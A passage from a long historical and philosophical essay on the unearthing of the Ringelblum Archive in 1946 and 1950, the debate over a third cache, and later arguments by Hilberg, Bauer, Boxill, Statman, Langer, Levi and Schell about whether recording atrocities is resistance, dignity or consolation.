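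Wasser certainly knew more than anyone else about where the papers were, but the Jewish Chronicle's *A new initiative will translate the works of Rachel Auerbach* may go too far in calling him the only person alive who knew. On 1 March 1944, six days before the Germans found his bunker, Ringelblum wrote to Adolf and Basia Berman that he wanted YIVO and his old friend Raphael Mahler, both in New York, to know about "the store under 68". Bańkowska and Haska, in *…w podziemiach wymienionych domów zakopane są…*, read this as 68 Nowolipki Street. The Bermans survived the war, so somebody might have found the place even if Wasser had died.

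Knowing the address was not enough, because the house lay under rubble. The Central Committee of Jews in Poland, which represented the survivors, first discussed digging for buried archives on 22 March 1945. Berman wanted the committee to ask the authorities to provide Germans for the work. In August Wasser applied to the city's reconstruction office for permission to dig at Nowolipki Street and at 34 Świętojerska Street, and he received it within four days.

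The historical commission, which worked under the Committee, estimated that ten labourers would need sixty days at the first address and seventy at the second. They would have to remove three hundred loads of rubble. The commission put the cost at just over 11,000 złotys, and neither it nor the Committee had the money. That May, the Committee had decided to sell a shipment of coffee from abroad to pay for its most urgent needs.

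Kassow gives Auerbach most of the credit for getting the search started. At a ceremony in April 1946 for the third anniversary of the uprising, she said, "Even if the ruins reach five storeys high, we must find the Archive." Bańkowska and Haska think he gives her too much credit. The Committee had returned to the question of a search in February, when the Jewish Labor Committee, an American organisation, promised to pay. The search therefore already had a sponsor when Auerbach spoke, which supports their view, though she had probably been pressing people for months. By June the estimated cost had risen to 250,000 złotys, of which the Americans paid 200,000.

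### The dig of September 1946

Herman Sobel, an engineer who had recently come from Lwów, drew the plans. In *How the Ringelblum Archive was Unearthed*, Auerbach (1946) dates the start of the work to the end of August, while Bańkowska and Haska date it to mid-September. Labourers cleared tons of rubble from a small patch of ground, sank a shaft and broke through the vault into the cellars, part of which had survived the destruction of the house.

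Michał Borwicz, a member of the historical commission who watched the dig, remembered that even Wasser was confused, because people had once entered the cellar a different way. The workers pushed a long spike into the earth, centimetre by centimetre, until it struck something hard. On the afternoon of 18 September they dug out the tin boxes.

Auerbach was not there, although the Jewish Chronicle places her beside Wasser. By her account, she reached Warsaw the next morning and sat for more than an hour outside the room that held the boxes before anyone told her about them. On the way, she had imagined an empty hole and rotting papers, thrown aside by looters angry at finding no gold. She wrote that the workers had found eight boxes, six in one cellar and two in another. Borwicz counted eight and two, and historians accept his total of ten.

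A well-known film of the discovery shows Wasser and Borwicz lifting out the boxes. Bańkowska and Haska conclude that the director, Natan Gross, staged the scene afterwards, because the footage shows no labourers and none of the supports that held up the ceiling. The footage is still good evidence of the condition of the boxes and papers.

### Damage and repair

Nobody had soldered the boxes shut in 1942, and water had got in. The papers had swollen and grown mould, and they pressed so tightly against the metal that the workers cut the boxes open to avoid tearing the pages. In a passage that Majchrowska quotes, Borwicz describes how the staff separated thousands of sheets by hand, laid each on tissue paper and kept changing the tissue, and how thin paper broke at the slightest shock.

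Water had washed out some of the poor wartime ink, but most of the handwriting, in ink and pencil, was still legible. The photographs were more badly damaged, because the damp dissolved their surface and stuck piles of prints together. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum counts 76 that more or less survived.

By 25 November a team of ten had listed what was there. Wasser attached cards to the documents, naming authors and contributors whom only he could identify. Without those cards, historians would know much less about who wrote the texts. Dawid Graber and Nachum Grzywacz had signed the wills they buried with the first cache, but most of the archive's writers had been more careful about giving their names.

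### The milk cans

In November 1947 the new Jewish Historical Institute warned the Committee that papers still in the ground might not last another winter. The Committee set aside five million złotys to dig up various archives and photocopy the documents already found, but in 1948 it spent first on the monument to the ghetto's heroes. The Joint Distribution Committee, Ringelblum's employer before the war, paid for the digging when it resumed in 1949. The workers dug in the wrong place, opening twelve cellars on Świętojerska Street, where they found explosives and German bayonets.

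The rest of the archive was under the same building on Nowolipki Street as the tin boxes. On 1 December 1950 builders preparing the ground for a housing estate dug into two milk cans. Władysław Wójcik, a technician on the site, realised what they were and told his manager, who put a guard on them until the institute's directors arrived.

Wójcik said six weeks later that the digger had broken the cans and the wind had blown papers about. Majchrowska, in *68th anniversary of discovering the second part of the Ringelblum Archive*, notes that the cans show no sign of serious damage. Someone had soldered the cans shut, and Bergman, in *Discovering second part of Archive*, calls the condition of the contents excellent. The cans had been in the ground for nearly eight years and the boxes for only four, so the seal affected the condition of the papers more than the time underground did.

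Nobody looked for the cans in 1946, although the searchers were already in the cellars. Bańkowska and Haska think Wasser did not know the cans were there. Both caches were under the same house, but the survivors had directions to only one. Israel Lichtenstein, who had looked after the cans, died in the uprising.

### Was there a third cache?

The group is usually said to have buried a last batch of papers at 34 Świętojerska Street just before the uprising, but Bańkowska and Haska suspect that this batch never existed. They point out that in 1950, before the builders found the cans, two historians in Warsaw wrote that the second part of the archive was on Świętojerska Street and ran up to April 1943. After the cans turned up elsewhere, one of the historians, Bernard Mark, wrote of a third part instead, citing the ghetto fighter Marek Edelman.

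Edelman probably had little contact with Oyneg Shabes. He belonged to the Bund, which had hidden its own archive a few doors away, and the two archives may have become confused. Shmuel Winter, who helped pay for Oyneg Shabes's work, wrote in February 1943 that the work had almost stopped and that everyone was getting ready to flee. Ringelblum's letter of March 1944 has no code name for a store on Świętojerska Street. Bańkowska and Haska suggest that Lichtenstein was supposed to move the milk cans there but never managed to.

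The main testimony against Bańkowska and Haska's view comes from Wasser, who said after the war that the group had kept working until early April 1943. In 1964 he still spoke of a missing part, and according to EHRI he found a bundle of Winter's worn diaries from it. Bańkowska and Haska reply that Winter worked in that block and probably kept a private diary with him.

Later searches have not settled the matter. In 1949 workers dug under only one wing of the building, and later in the 1950s builders dug up the ground again for the Chinese embassy. Edelman remembered a spot one metre down, under the threshold of a cellar compartment. In 2003 Wiener Zeitung reported that Uri Mintzger, an Israeli student, had matched Edelman's memories to a modern city plan and placed the spot in the embassy's garden. Archaeologists dug there that year and found nothing.

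Bańkowska and Haska's explanation fits the documents better than the traditional one, though nobody can prove that a box was never there. If they are right, the survival of everything the group buried depended on a single cellar.

### How large the archive is

The archive has some 35,000 pages, a figure that the Jewish Historical Institute and news reports give as the number of documents. *Archiwum Ringelbluma w 36 tomach* (Bergman, 2024) gives the institute's count as 2,063 archival units, each holding one to more than ten documents, on 29,000 sheets with over 35,000 written pages. The Mémorial de la Shoah gives the totals as 35,369 pages and about 6,000 documents.

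| | Archival units | Sheets | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cache, found 1946 | 1,505 | 20,740 | 25,540 |
| Second cache, found 1950 | 558 | about 8,000 | about 9,800 |
| Whole archive | 2,063 | about 29,000 | 35,369 |

The page count for the second cache was calculated by subtraction. Niezalezna.pl's *21 tysięcy dokumentów o Zagładzie* (2026) mistakenly describes the first cache's 21,000 sheets as "21 thousand documents" in its headline.

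Epsztein (2008), in *Nieznane dokumenty z Archiwum Ringelbluma*, estimates that the institute in Warsaw holds over 95 per cent of the known documents. It gave 43 to Yad Vashem in 1995, and several dozen have gone missing from its collection. More than 130 are in two other public collections. A few of these are papers that the group smuggled to the Polish underground before the burials. The others come from the boxes dug up in 1946 and belong to Wasser's collection at YIVO in New York.

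### In court

Ringelblum had wanted the archive to go before a tribunal, and its makers collected material for that purpose. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the files are repetitive because they were meant to document, town by town, what the Germans did and when, who gave the orders and who helped.

The Nuremberg trial, the best known of the tribunals, was nearly over when the boxes were dug up. The judges began reading their verdict twelve days later, on 30 September 1946, while staff in Warsaw were still separating wet paper. Neither the museum nor the Jewish Historical Institute, in their accounts of the archive, names a defendant whom a court convicted on its contents. Individual documents may well have reached prosecutors in later cases, but on this evidence the archive was much less useful in court than Ringelblum had hoped.

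Auerbach influenced the law more than the papers did. In the ghetto, in the winter of 1942–43, she had interviewed Abraham Krzepicki, a young man who had escaped from Treblinka. In November 1945 she visited the camp's site with a Polish state commission investigating German crimes. She also wrote guidelines for taking survivors' testimony. In 1950 she and several colleagues left the historical commission, where Jewish communists were gaining influence, and she emigrated to Israel.

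From 1954 Auerbach ran Yad Vashem's department for collecting testimony. She thought historians relied too much on German papers, which covered the murderers but not their victims. In 1961 Israel tried Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews from across Europe. Auerbach gathered survivors' testimonies for the trial in Jerusalem and gave evidence herself about spiritual life in the Warsaw Ghetto. By 1965 the department held 3,000 testimonies in fifteen languages.

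In her testimony about spiritual life, Auerbach told the court about the people on the trains Eichmann had sent to death camps, much as Oyneg Shabes had tried to do. Her testimony was not needed to prove that he had sent the trains. It is hard to measure how far she drew on the group's methods, since survivors who had not belonged to it also set up historical commissions after the war. But she had learned to interview witnesses in Oyneg Shabes, and she spent the rest of her working life interviewing them.

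### What only this archive preserves

According to the Jewish Historical Institute, most of the material has no counterpart in any other archive. This is clearest for small towns. The archive holds accounts from about 300 Jewish communities, by Person and Żółkiewska's count. Refugees in Warsaw described what had happened in their hometowns from 1939 to 1941, and most of them were dead by the end of 1942. For many of these places, theirs are the only accounts of those years by people who had been inside the community.

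The archive's reports are also historians' only source on Guta's smuggling and on nearly all the other women Cecylia Słapakowa interviewed. The archive's collection of underground newspapers from the ghetto is exceptional.

Other documents are valuable because of when they were written. Krzepicki described the layout of Treblinka and the arrival of the trains within months of being there, while the Germans were still using the camp. Historians would know about the camp without him, because other survivors described it after the war. The files also hold population figures from after the Great Deportation. According to those quoted by the National WWII Museum, the ghetto had 51,458 children under ten before July 1942 and 498 by November.

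### Why readers came slowly

The historical commission recognised the value of the find at once. In November 1946, when the first catalogue had just been finished, its leaders decided to start preparing the archive for publication. Bergman wrote in 2024 that the full set, in 36 volumes, had only just been completed.

The condition of the papers and the number of languages in them caused some of the delay. Damp, mould and rust had damaged many of the papers, and few people could read all the languages. EHRI's *Podziemne Archiwum Getta Warszawskiego* lists Russian, French, Ukrainian, Romanian, Italian and English as well as Polish, Yiddish, Hebrew and German. The Germans had murdered most of the people in Poland who could have read the Yiddish without training.

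Politics probably slowed the work too. Auerbach's resignation shows how the political climate was changing in 1950. That December, a New Zealand newspaper, the Greymouth Evening Star (1950), printed a 51-word report on the milk cans from the Polish news agency. According to the report, the papers in the cans contained information about "many outstanding Polish Resistance leaders". The word "Jews" does not appear in it. Ringelblum had told his writers to record everything, including Jewish policemen who took bribes and Poles who helped the Germans. A communist government would have found much of that awkward to print.

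Money was short for decades. In 2003 the Wiener Zeitung reported that the institute had five large storerooms of holdings that nobody had fully gone through. Badly paid Polish volunteers and young Austrians doing memorial service were sorting them. UNESCO had added the Ringelblum Archive to its Memory of the World register in June 1999, before the archive had a satisfactory inventory. Epsztein's *Nowy inwentarz Podziemnego Archiwum Getta Warszawskiego (Archiwum Ringelbluma)* dates the work on a new inventory to 2000–2003. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum helped pay for it.

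The institute began the full edition in 1997, stopped in 2000 and resumed in 2011. It has put scans of the documents online, and in 2017 it started translating the volumes into English. Ringelblum had told Wasser that others could sort the papers after the war, and it took them 78 years to print everything. Most of the archive is still little known outside a small group of specialists.

### The anniversary, and what the makers had asked for

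The eightieth anniversary of the first find fell on 18 September 2026. dzieje.pl's *W Żydowskim Instytucie Historycznym uroczystości z okazji 80. rocznicy odnalezienia Archiwum Ringelbluma* (2026) lists an exhibition tour, an academic seminar and concerts at the institute in Warsaw. That month the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York opened an exhibition the institute had developed. It shows nearly a dozen original items, including an invitation to a Passover seder and one of the ten metal boxes. Its title comes from the text in the archive addressed to a "faithful friend". JNS reports that the exhibition runs until 14 February.

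Most historians had assumed that Nachum Grzywacz, who helped bury the boxes and had asked readers to remember his name, died during the Great Deportation. According to Niezalezna.pl, the historian Agnieszka Żółkiewska cited testimony at the Warsaw conference that he lived for at least several months longer and married, and that his wife got out of the ghetto.

Other personal requests have also been met, at least in part. Gela Seksztajn, who had trimmed her pictures to fit the boxes, wanted people to see them. The archive holds more than 300 of her drawings and watercolours, and in 2011 the institute published a separate volume of her papers and art. Her husband, Lichtenstein, had wanted relatives overseas to learn what became of the family. Anyone can now read his will online, though it came to light too late for some of those relatives.

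The larger hopes for the archive were less fully met. It could not bring the killers to trial by itself, and many of them never faced a court. Graber had wanted it to alert the world, and Gustawa Jarecka had wanted to throw a stone under the wheel of history to stop it. Millions of people have since learned about the Warsaw Ghetto, partly from these papers, yet genocide has happened again, including in Rwanda in 1994. No archive could achieve what Graber and Jarecka hoped for without governments willing to act on it.

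On 29 July 1942, a week into the Great Deportation, the group met to discuss who should own the archive and what should happen to it if they all died. Abraham Lewin noted the meeting in his diary. The outcome was better than they had reason to expect. Three of them survived, and the papers went to a Jewish institute in their own city and were cared for by strangers.

### The records nobody found

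People know about Oyneg Shabes because its papers were found, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens to buried papers. After the war, searchers looked for the archive of the Jewish Fighting Organisation, supposedly hidden at 34 Dzielna Street, and dug through a bunker at 59 Nowolipie Street where they hoped to find documents. Neither search is known to have produced any. Nobody knows how many diaries burned with their owners in other cellars.

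Hersh Wasser's lists closely match the contents of the first cache, but another list covers more than 700 printed items, such as tickets, invitations, visiting cards and posters, and none of them has survived. Bańkowska and Haska think the group may have failed to get these items to the school in time. Historians know about them only because the list itself was put in the boxes.

Usually there is no list of the archives that were hidden, so historians can't tell what share of them was recovered. Suppose searchers found five archives in occupied Europe. Historians would have the same papers to study whether ten groups had hidden archives or a hundred had, but a hidden archive's chance of reaching a reader would be one in two in the first case and one in twenty in the second.

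## Since 1945: is keeping a record resistance, dignity or consolation?

A hidden record may never reach a reader, so the case for making one is weak if it depends only on how readers later use it. Since 1945, historians and philosophers have looked for value in the act of recording itself. Some call it resistance and others an expression of self-respect, while sceptics suspect that these descriptions mainly comfort people who were not there.

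### Resistance as an effect or as a refusal

In 1961 the historian Raul Hilberg, who had fled Vienna as a boy, published a study of how the Germans organised the murder of Europe's Jews. He found almost no Jewish resistance, by which he meant armed opposition. He judged it by German casualties, which he thought came to at most a few hundred dead and wounded. Even in Warsaw, the SS general who crushed the uprising reported fewer than twenty of his men killed. The Ringelblum Archive, which the Germans never found, caused no casualties, so by Hilberg's measure it was not resistance.

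Some critics attacked Hilberg's evidence. Yuri Suhl, who published an anthology on Jewish resistance in 1968, called him "the leading exponent of the theory of Jewish passivity". According to *Jewish Resistance to the Nazis* (2013), Suhl thought Hilberg had found so little evidence of resistance because he had not looked for Jewish sources. The complaint is fair, since Hilberg worked largely from German files, but more Jewish documents would not have changed the number of German casualties.

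Hilberg and the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim blamed Jewish compliance on a 2,000-year-old "ghetto mentality", and Bettelheim condemned Anne Frank's family for not keeping a gun. In a review of Nechama Tec's book on resistance, the historian Deborah Lipstadt points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt found this explanation ludicrous. Arendt agreed that Jews had not fought back, but said that no other group the Nazis oppressed had either.

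The Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer questioned the definition of resistance. He used the Hebrew word *amidah*, which he translated as "standing up against" (quoted in a Jewish Journal review, 2010). He first counted as resistance any group action that people consciously took against known or suspected German laws, actions or intentions, and later included actions by individuals. Smuggling food, teaching children and caring for the sick could all qualify, as well as armed revolt. Oyneg Shabes qualifies easily, because its members risked their lives so that the Germans would not control what later generations knew about the ghetto.

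So wide a definition may exclude almost nothing. Nobody could live on the official ration, so everyone who ate more was defying German policy. Guta, the young woman in Cecylia Słapakowa's study, smuggled goods to feed her family, while some dealers smuggled to get rich. Applying the same word to Guta, these dealers and Mordecai Anielewicz conveys little about any of them. Bauer's requirement that people act consciously against the Germans partly solves this problem. It excludes a profiteer who would have traded under any government, includes the archive and leaves Guta as a borderline case. But to apply it, historians have to know what people intended, and they don't know this for most of the dead.

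Hilberg also later argued that when historians present rare acts of resistance as typical, readers start to imagine a struggle between two sides, however unequal, instead of the killing of defenceless people. Readers could get this impression even if historians defined resistance precisely, because most people assume that resistance hinders somebody.

Bauer and Hilberg were largely answering different questions. Bauer defined resistance by what people did and why, and Hilberg defined it by its effect on the Germans. The archive was resistance if the word means only a refusal. The group's reports to London were also meant to have an effect, but they mostly failed to save lives.

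Teachers have also changed how they use the word "resistance". An educator interviewed by Yad Vashem recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s people learned that armed resistance was the only kind. She no longer feels a need to apologise for including other kinds, or for calling the fighters brave.

### Self-respect when protest will change nothing

In *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976), the philosopher Bernard Boxill considered why anyone should refuse if refusing makes no difference. He drew on a dispute between two Black American leaders at the start of the twentieth century. Booker T. Washington accepted that protest could sometimes improve conditions, but he thought that people who protested about an injustice they could not put right themselves were appealing for sympathy, which was not self-respecting. W. E. B. Du Bois replied that people who never openly expressed their outrage would eventually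 lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice in other ways.

Boxill's defense of Du Bois starts with someone who has to act deferentially to stay safe. Other people can't tell whether he is pretending or has really come to think himself inferior. After years of this he may not know either, since people easily deceive themselves about this. To be sure that he still believes in his own worth, he needs evidence. Open protest provides it, because a servile person would be unlikely to take the risk. He therefore has a reason to protest even when it won't stop the injustice and may get him hurt.

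Vasanthakumar (2026), in *Repairing Self Respect*, considers the possibility that staying calm is a better sign of self-respect than protesting. That may be true of someone facing an occasional insult, since a secure person might not need to prove anything. But oppression can wear down a person's sense of having equal moral status, which is the starting point of an argument quoted in Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020). People who have been starved and humiliated for three years may therefore have good reason to want the evidence that Boxill describes.

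Thomas Hill addressed the suspicion that people who protest without hope of success only want to feel pure. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, notes that people commonly either admire such protests or think them foolish and self-righteous. He defended the admirers, arguing that such a protest can be commendable because of the values it expresses, whatever its results. It also lets people dissociate themselves from a wrong that their own group is committing. The 2003 London march against the invasion of Iraq, which LSE's *What's the Point of Protest* (2023) discusses, shows how this might work. About 1.5 million people marched and Britain went to war anyway, but the marchers had made clear that the government was not acting for them.

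Hill's idea about dissociating oneself from wrongdoing fits the Warsaw Jews' essays on the Jewish police much better than their accounts of German crimes. No one would have mistaken them for partners of the Germans. But the police came from their own community, and by describing the policemen's bribery and brutality, the writers separated themselves from these men. The charge of wanting to look pure fits the writers less well, since they worked in secret and Israel Lichtenstein wrote that he wanted no praise.

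In *Symbolic Value*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1997) discusses Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German pastor who opposed Hitler. Bonhoeffer was in a café in 1940 when news came that France had fallen. He gave the Nazi salute and told a friend that refusing was not worth the risk. Adams thinks Bonhoeffer's secret opposition was defensible and perhaps heroic, but that refusing the salute would also have been admirable, even though it would probably have done no good. A symbolic act can thus have value and still be a mistake if it takes away a person's chance to do more.

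### Statman's argument from the Warsaw uprising

In 2008 the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman took up a related problem about violence. Most philosophers who write on self-defence accept a "success condition", under which a victim may harm an attacker only if this has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. The fighters in the Warsaw Ghetto had almost no chance of saving themselves or anyone else. The condition therefore seems to imply that they were wrong to kill German soldiers, which few people can believe.

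Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes the main steps of Statman's solution at length. They can be set out as follows.

1. An attacker threatens a victim's body, and also threatens the victim's honour by treating the victim as a mere object.
2. A person's worth depends in some real sense on how others see them, so honour, unlike human dignity, is something a person can lose.
3. People whose honour is under threat need "concrete acts of resistance", as well as private thoughts of their own worth, to protect it.
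4. Determined resistance, however hopeless, reaffirms honour. Statman first says that it necessarily succeeds in this, and later that it almost necessarily does.

It follows that the fighters did meet the success condition, because they were defending their honour and succeeded.

Statman supports this by claiming that the fighters knew they were doomed and fought for "three lines in history". The phrase is usually credited to Aharon Liebeskind, who led Jewish fighters in Kraków, not Warsaw, but the Warsaw evidence largely supports Statman. Marek Edelman, one of the leaders, later told students that there had been no hope "that someone would be saved", according to POLIN Museum's *April 19, 1943*. Anielewicz wrote in his last letter that almost everyone would be killed sooner or later. In the version in Echoes and Reflections' *Personal Testimonies* (2017), he was also glad that a radio station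 had reported the fighting and that people outside the wall remembered them.

The Warsaw Ghetto uprising was not purely a fight for honour. Anielewicz counted revenge among the fighters' achievements. Ringelblum, quoted in Israel National News' *Warsaw Ghetto Uprising*, wrote that people in the ghetto wanted the enemy "to pay heavily for life" and would not let themselves be expelled again. Inflicting losses to resist deportation is an ordinary aim of self-defence, even if it was very unlikely to stop the Germans.

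### Would honour justify any futile violence?

If resistance always protects honour, the success condition never rules anything out. A victim could apparently use any amount of violence and call it successful. Statman can reply that victims may still harm only the attacker, and only in proportion to the threat. But it is hard to say how much harm is proportionate to a threat to someone's honour.

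In *Futile Resistance as Protest*, Flanigan (2023) argues that neither Statman's account nor Frowe's works. Statman thinks threats to honour are fairly minor by themselves. To justify serious violence when the victim can't prevent the physical attack, he lets that attack set the limit, which he admits is odd. The philosopher Helen Frowe, who prefers to speak of moral standing, says that the threat to standing grows with the physical attack and adds to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that death has a seriousness of 100, an assault 70 and the accompanying threat to the victim's standing 30. The assault and the threat to standing are together as serious as death. If the victim can only kill the attacker or do nothing, Frowe's view would permit killing in response to an assault that would not justify it by itself.

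*Necessity and Liability* (Bowen, 2016) tests the appeal to honour on a victim who could walk away from a would-be murderer at no risk and call the police, but stays and kills him. Bowen thinks honour might justify breaking the attacker's leg here, but not killing him. If this is right, honour can justify some extra violence, but only within limits.

That answers much of the charge in the case of Warsaw. The fighters had no safe retreat, and the people they shot at were there to deport them to their deaths. If the threat to honour grows with the physical threat, a great deal of force is permissible against the murder of a whole community.

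Bowen's other objection is more damaging. He asks why anyone has to get hurt if the purpose is to express one's worth. He borrows the point from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asked why society could not condemn a crime just as well with a solemn public statement as with punishment. Statman replies that Gandhi, whose followers did not fight back, was safe from degradation because he had stopped caring about honour. Bowen thinks this misses the point, since people should look for harmless ways to affirm their honour.

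Oyneg Shabes adds to the difficulty because its members lived in the same ghetto as the fighters and asserted their worth with pencils and paper. Ringelblum evidently thought cultural work could be honourable. In a message quoted by Yad Vashem, he gives the motto of Jewish community leaders as "To Live with Honor and to Die with Honor" and praises the last activists for their loyalty to Jewish culture. If writing was enough to protect honour, honour can't explain why the fighters were justified in killing.

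Hereth turns this into a dilemma. Either people who did not fight kept their honour, in which case violence was unnecessary, or they lost it, which insults most of the Holocaust's victims. Religious critics of the uprising had made a similar complaint. An article in Dei'ah veDibur, an ultra-Orthodox publication, accuses the fighters of sacrificing themselves for vain glory and says their fame led people to speak of the other victims with contempt. The attack on their motives is unfair to people who were going to be killed whatever they did, but the complaint about how others used their fame is more reasonable.

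Statman (2023), in *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense*, rejects Hereth's criticism. He had already said in his original argument that a right to fight is compatible with advice not to, and he left open whether it might be better to rise above honour altogether. This helps him somewhat, because someone can have a right without being disgraced for not using it. But his argument still needs honour to be at risk when people do nothing, so Hereth's dilemma remains.

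Flanigan treats futile resistance as a form of protest rather than defence. He argues that it is justified because it is a fitting response to a terrible wrong, much as gratitude is a fitting response to kindness. He gives the example of Frederick Douglass, who while enslaved told the "slave breaker" Covey that he meant to resist "come what might", and did. Flanigan says that victims are not obliged to respond this way, so those who did not fight have nothing to be ashamed of. He also thinks that words are sometimes too weak to express the rejection a wrong deserves, which would explain why some people in the ghetto felt that writing was no longer enough.

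### From fighting to writing

Much of this debate, such as whether resisters had a good chance of success or chose the least harmful method, does not apply to writers, because a diary injures no one. But writers do have to justify the risks they create for other people. If the Gestapo had found the papers, it could have punished the people named in them and perhaps everyone in the building. Słapakowa's study used initials, which gave some protection, but tenants who knew nothing about the boxes under their house had not agreed to the danger.

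Statman's account of the threat to honour applies well to record-keeping. The Germans treated people in the ghetto as numbers to be moved, and to write a corset-maker's biography or a note about a small girl's Yiddish is to treat each of them as a person. Writing also has an advantage in timing. Bowen argues that once an attack has begun, the attacker has already violated the victim's honour, so a blow can only restore it, not defend it. A blow struck the next day looks more like revenge, a problem that writing avoids even years later.

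Flanigan's theory applies less well to the archive, because he says that a protest must be directed at the people responsible for the wrong. He writes that "shouting into the void" may be cathartic or poetic but is not a fitting protest. The group hid its work from the Germans, so the archive was not a protest of this kind while it lay in the cellar. The material that Ringelblum meant for a tribunal could have become such a protest if prosecutors had read it out to the accused.

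Secrecy is a problem for Boxill's argument too, since Du Bois wanted people to express their outrage openly, but the part about evidence still works. Someone who had flattered officials all day to keep a soup kitchen open could write down what he thought of them that night, and he would then have evidence that he had been pretending. Hereth quotes the philosopher Carol Hay, who holds that simply recognising that something is wrong can be a form of resistance when nothing else is possible. She also worries that people may only imagine that they are resisting inwardly. It is harder to imagine having written a page when you haven't, and in Oyneg Shabes a colleague was waiting to receive it.

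### Langer and Levi against consolation

The American literary scholar Lawrence Langer spent years studying videotaped interviews with survivors, and he objected to readers and interviewers who looked in them for dignity, moral growth or the triumph of the human spirit. In one interview he described in 1991, the interviewers told a woman she had survived because she had guts. She insisted there had been no guts, just sheer stupidity. Langer thought listeners used words like "guts" to protect their belief that character makes a difference, although the Germans had often left people only what he called "choiceless choices".

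He would have had a good case against some uses of the archive. A reader who quotes David Graber's "We may now die in peace" and stops there, as if it were a victory, leaves out Gela Seksztajn's lament for the Jews of Europe and the contributor who apologised for using only dark colours. Ringelblum himself asked for the whole truth, and most of what the archive's makers buried is too grim to comfort anyone.

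Langer's argument is weaker when the writers themselves say that the work gave them satisfaction, as Lichtenstein did in his will. Dismissing this as an illusion would mean correcting a witness to fit a theory, which is what Langer objected to in the interviewers. Readers can believe Lichtenstein without concluding that the work made up for anything; he wrote on the same pages that he pitied his daughter.

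In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986), Primo Levi wrote that survivors like himself were not the true witnesses. They were a small, untypical minority who, through luck, skill or compromise, had not reached the bottom. Those who did had died or come back unable to speak. Levi added that the dead could not have left testimony even if they had had paper and pens, because starvation and exhaustion had taken away their ability to observe and remember long before they died.

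Nearly all the members of Oyneg Shabes died, so they were not survivors in Levi's sense, but his point still applies to them. Writing essays took food and strength, which many contributors had because of their Aleynhilf jobs. Most of the people dying on the floors of the refugee centres did not write. The group partly made up for this by sending interviewers to them and by taking statements from Winer and Krzepicki, who had escaped from death camps, but it could not get testimony from anyone who died in the gas chambers.

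Levi did not think this was a reason to stay silent. He kept writing, and called his testimony speaking by proxy for the dead. His argument implies that a record can be true and valuable and still leave out the worst of what happened. It also counts against the idea that the archive gave the ghetto's dead back their voices, since the archive did so for only some hundreds of them.

### Did the archive take the place of something that might have saved people?

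Someone who records a disaster instead of fighting it can seem to have given up. Whether that criticism is fair depends on the case, and first on what else the person could have done with the same time and money.

Until early 1942, the members of Oyneg Shabes knew of no plan to kill the Jews of Warsaw, and most of them already did relief work. The archive's money could have bought bread, and some of it did, for the archive's writers. Closing the archive probably would not have saved more than a few people.

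Once the members knew about the killing, the archive helped them to act. Hersh and Bluma Wasser could take Winer's testimony quickly because the group already had people who knew how to question a witness, check dates and make copies. The ghetto's dispute over arms raises the possibility that the members should have prepared to fight instead. Yitzhak Zuckerman, one of the commanders of the uprising, later described it as a war of "less than a thousand people" against a mighty army. The fighters could not arm the people they already had, so sixty more would have made little difference.

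Bonhoeffer gave a salute so that he could stay free for secret work, and Oyneg Shabes avoided open protest for a similar reason. The group could not have sent any reports abroad if it had denounced the Germans in the street.

It is harder to tell whether the work kept some members from escaping. Auerbach left the ghetto and survived. Lichtenstein stayed, but he had a wife and a small child, and nothing in his will shows that he had anywhere to take them.

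### Would its members have switched if a chance had appeared?

People can become attached to a task and carry on with it after something more useful becomes possible. The best evidence of whether this has happened is what they do when their situation changes. In the spring of 1942 Oyneg Shabes dropped its large study to send out news, although this risked exposing the archive. Later that year its leaders helped prepare for armed combat.

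They could have changed course sooner, since news of massacres farther east had reached Warsaw months before Winer did. But they could confirm little from inside a sealed district, so the delay does not suggest that they preferred recording to rescue.

### Did they believe in doom because it excused them?

The belief that nothing can be done is sometimes convenient, because it can free a person from dangerous or tedious work. Writing a farewell may also feel nobler than knocking on doors. One sign that someone holds the belief for convenience is that they adopted it before they had evidence and keep it despite evidence against it. Another is that they take fewer risks afterwards.

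Ringelblum resisted the worst conclusion for a long time, and the BBC broadcast of June 1942 revived his hopes. Graber and Lichtenstein expected to die when they wrote their wills, but they still risked being shot to bury papers in a cellar.

It is more plausible that hope, rather than despair, gave the members a convenient reason to carry on with the historical work they loved. Before 1942 they assumed that Polish Jewry would outlive the war. Anielewicz came to think that his own movement had wasted three years in this way. But the assumption was reasonable in 1940, when the Germans had not yet decided on extermination, and the group gave it up when the evidence changed.

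## Since 1982: does a record matter if nobody survives to read it?

By the autumn of 1942 the members of Oyneg Shabes had little hope for themselves or for Polish Jewry, but they still had readers in mind. Israel Lichtenstein wrote for relatives overseas, and Ringelblum wanted YIVO in New York to know where the papers were. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to read such records.

Nuclear weapons turned this from a religious subject into a political one. In 1961 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau asked what meaning the deaths of Homer's heroes would have had if everyone who could remember them had died at once. Two decades later the American journalist Jonathan Schell gave a much longer answer.

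### Schell on extinction and remembrance

In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) argued that a full-scale nuclear war could damage the ozone layer and the climate badly enough to end the human species. He admitted that this might not happen even if the superpowers used all their weapons, but he thought nobody had the right to take that risk.

He began by distinguishing the death of everyone alive from what he called the "second death", in which all the people who would have lived later are never born. To show the difference, he imagined a substance that sterilised everyone on earth and did no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," he wrote, yet the species would die out.

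Schell then explained why the second loss matters to people who won't live to see it. He borrowed the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of a "common world", made up of the institutions, cities, knowledge and works of art that people are born into and leave behind when they die. Remembrance is part of this world. Most people can expect others to attend their funeral, and Schell thought this consoles them. Extinction would leave nobody to mourn. Any works of art that survived "would stare off into a void", and a buried diary would likewise have no readers.

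Schell saw genocide as the closest thing to extinction that had already happened. When killers destroy a whole community, they also destroy most of the people who would have mourned the victims, put the killers on trial, forgiven them or remembered what happened. He called this "a small extinction". He quoted David Rousset, a French survivor of Buchenwald, who wrote that "when no witnesses are left, there can be no testimony". A few witnesses survived the camps, and people outside could listen to them, but extinction would leave no witnesses and nobody to listen.

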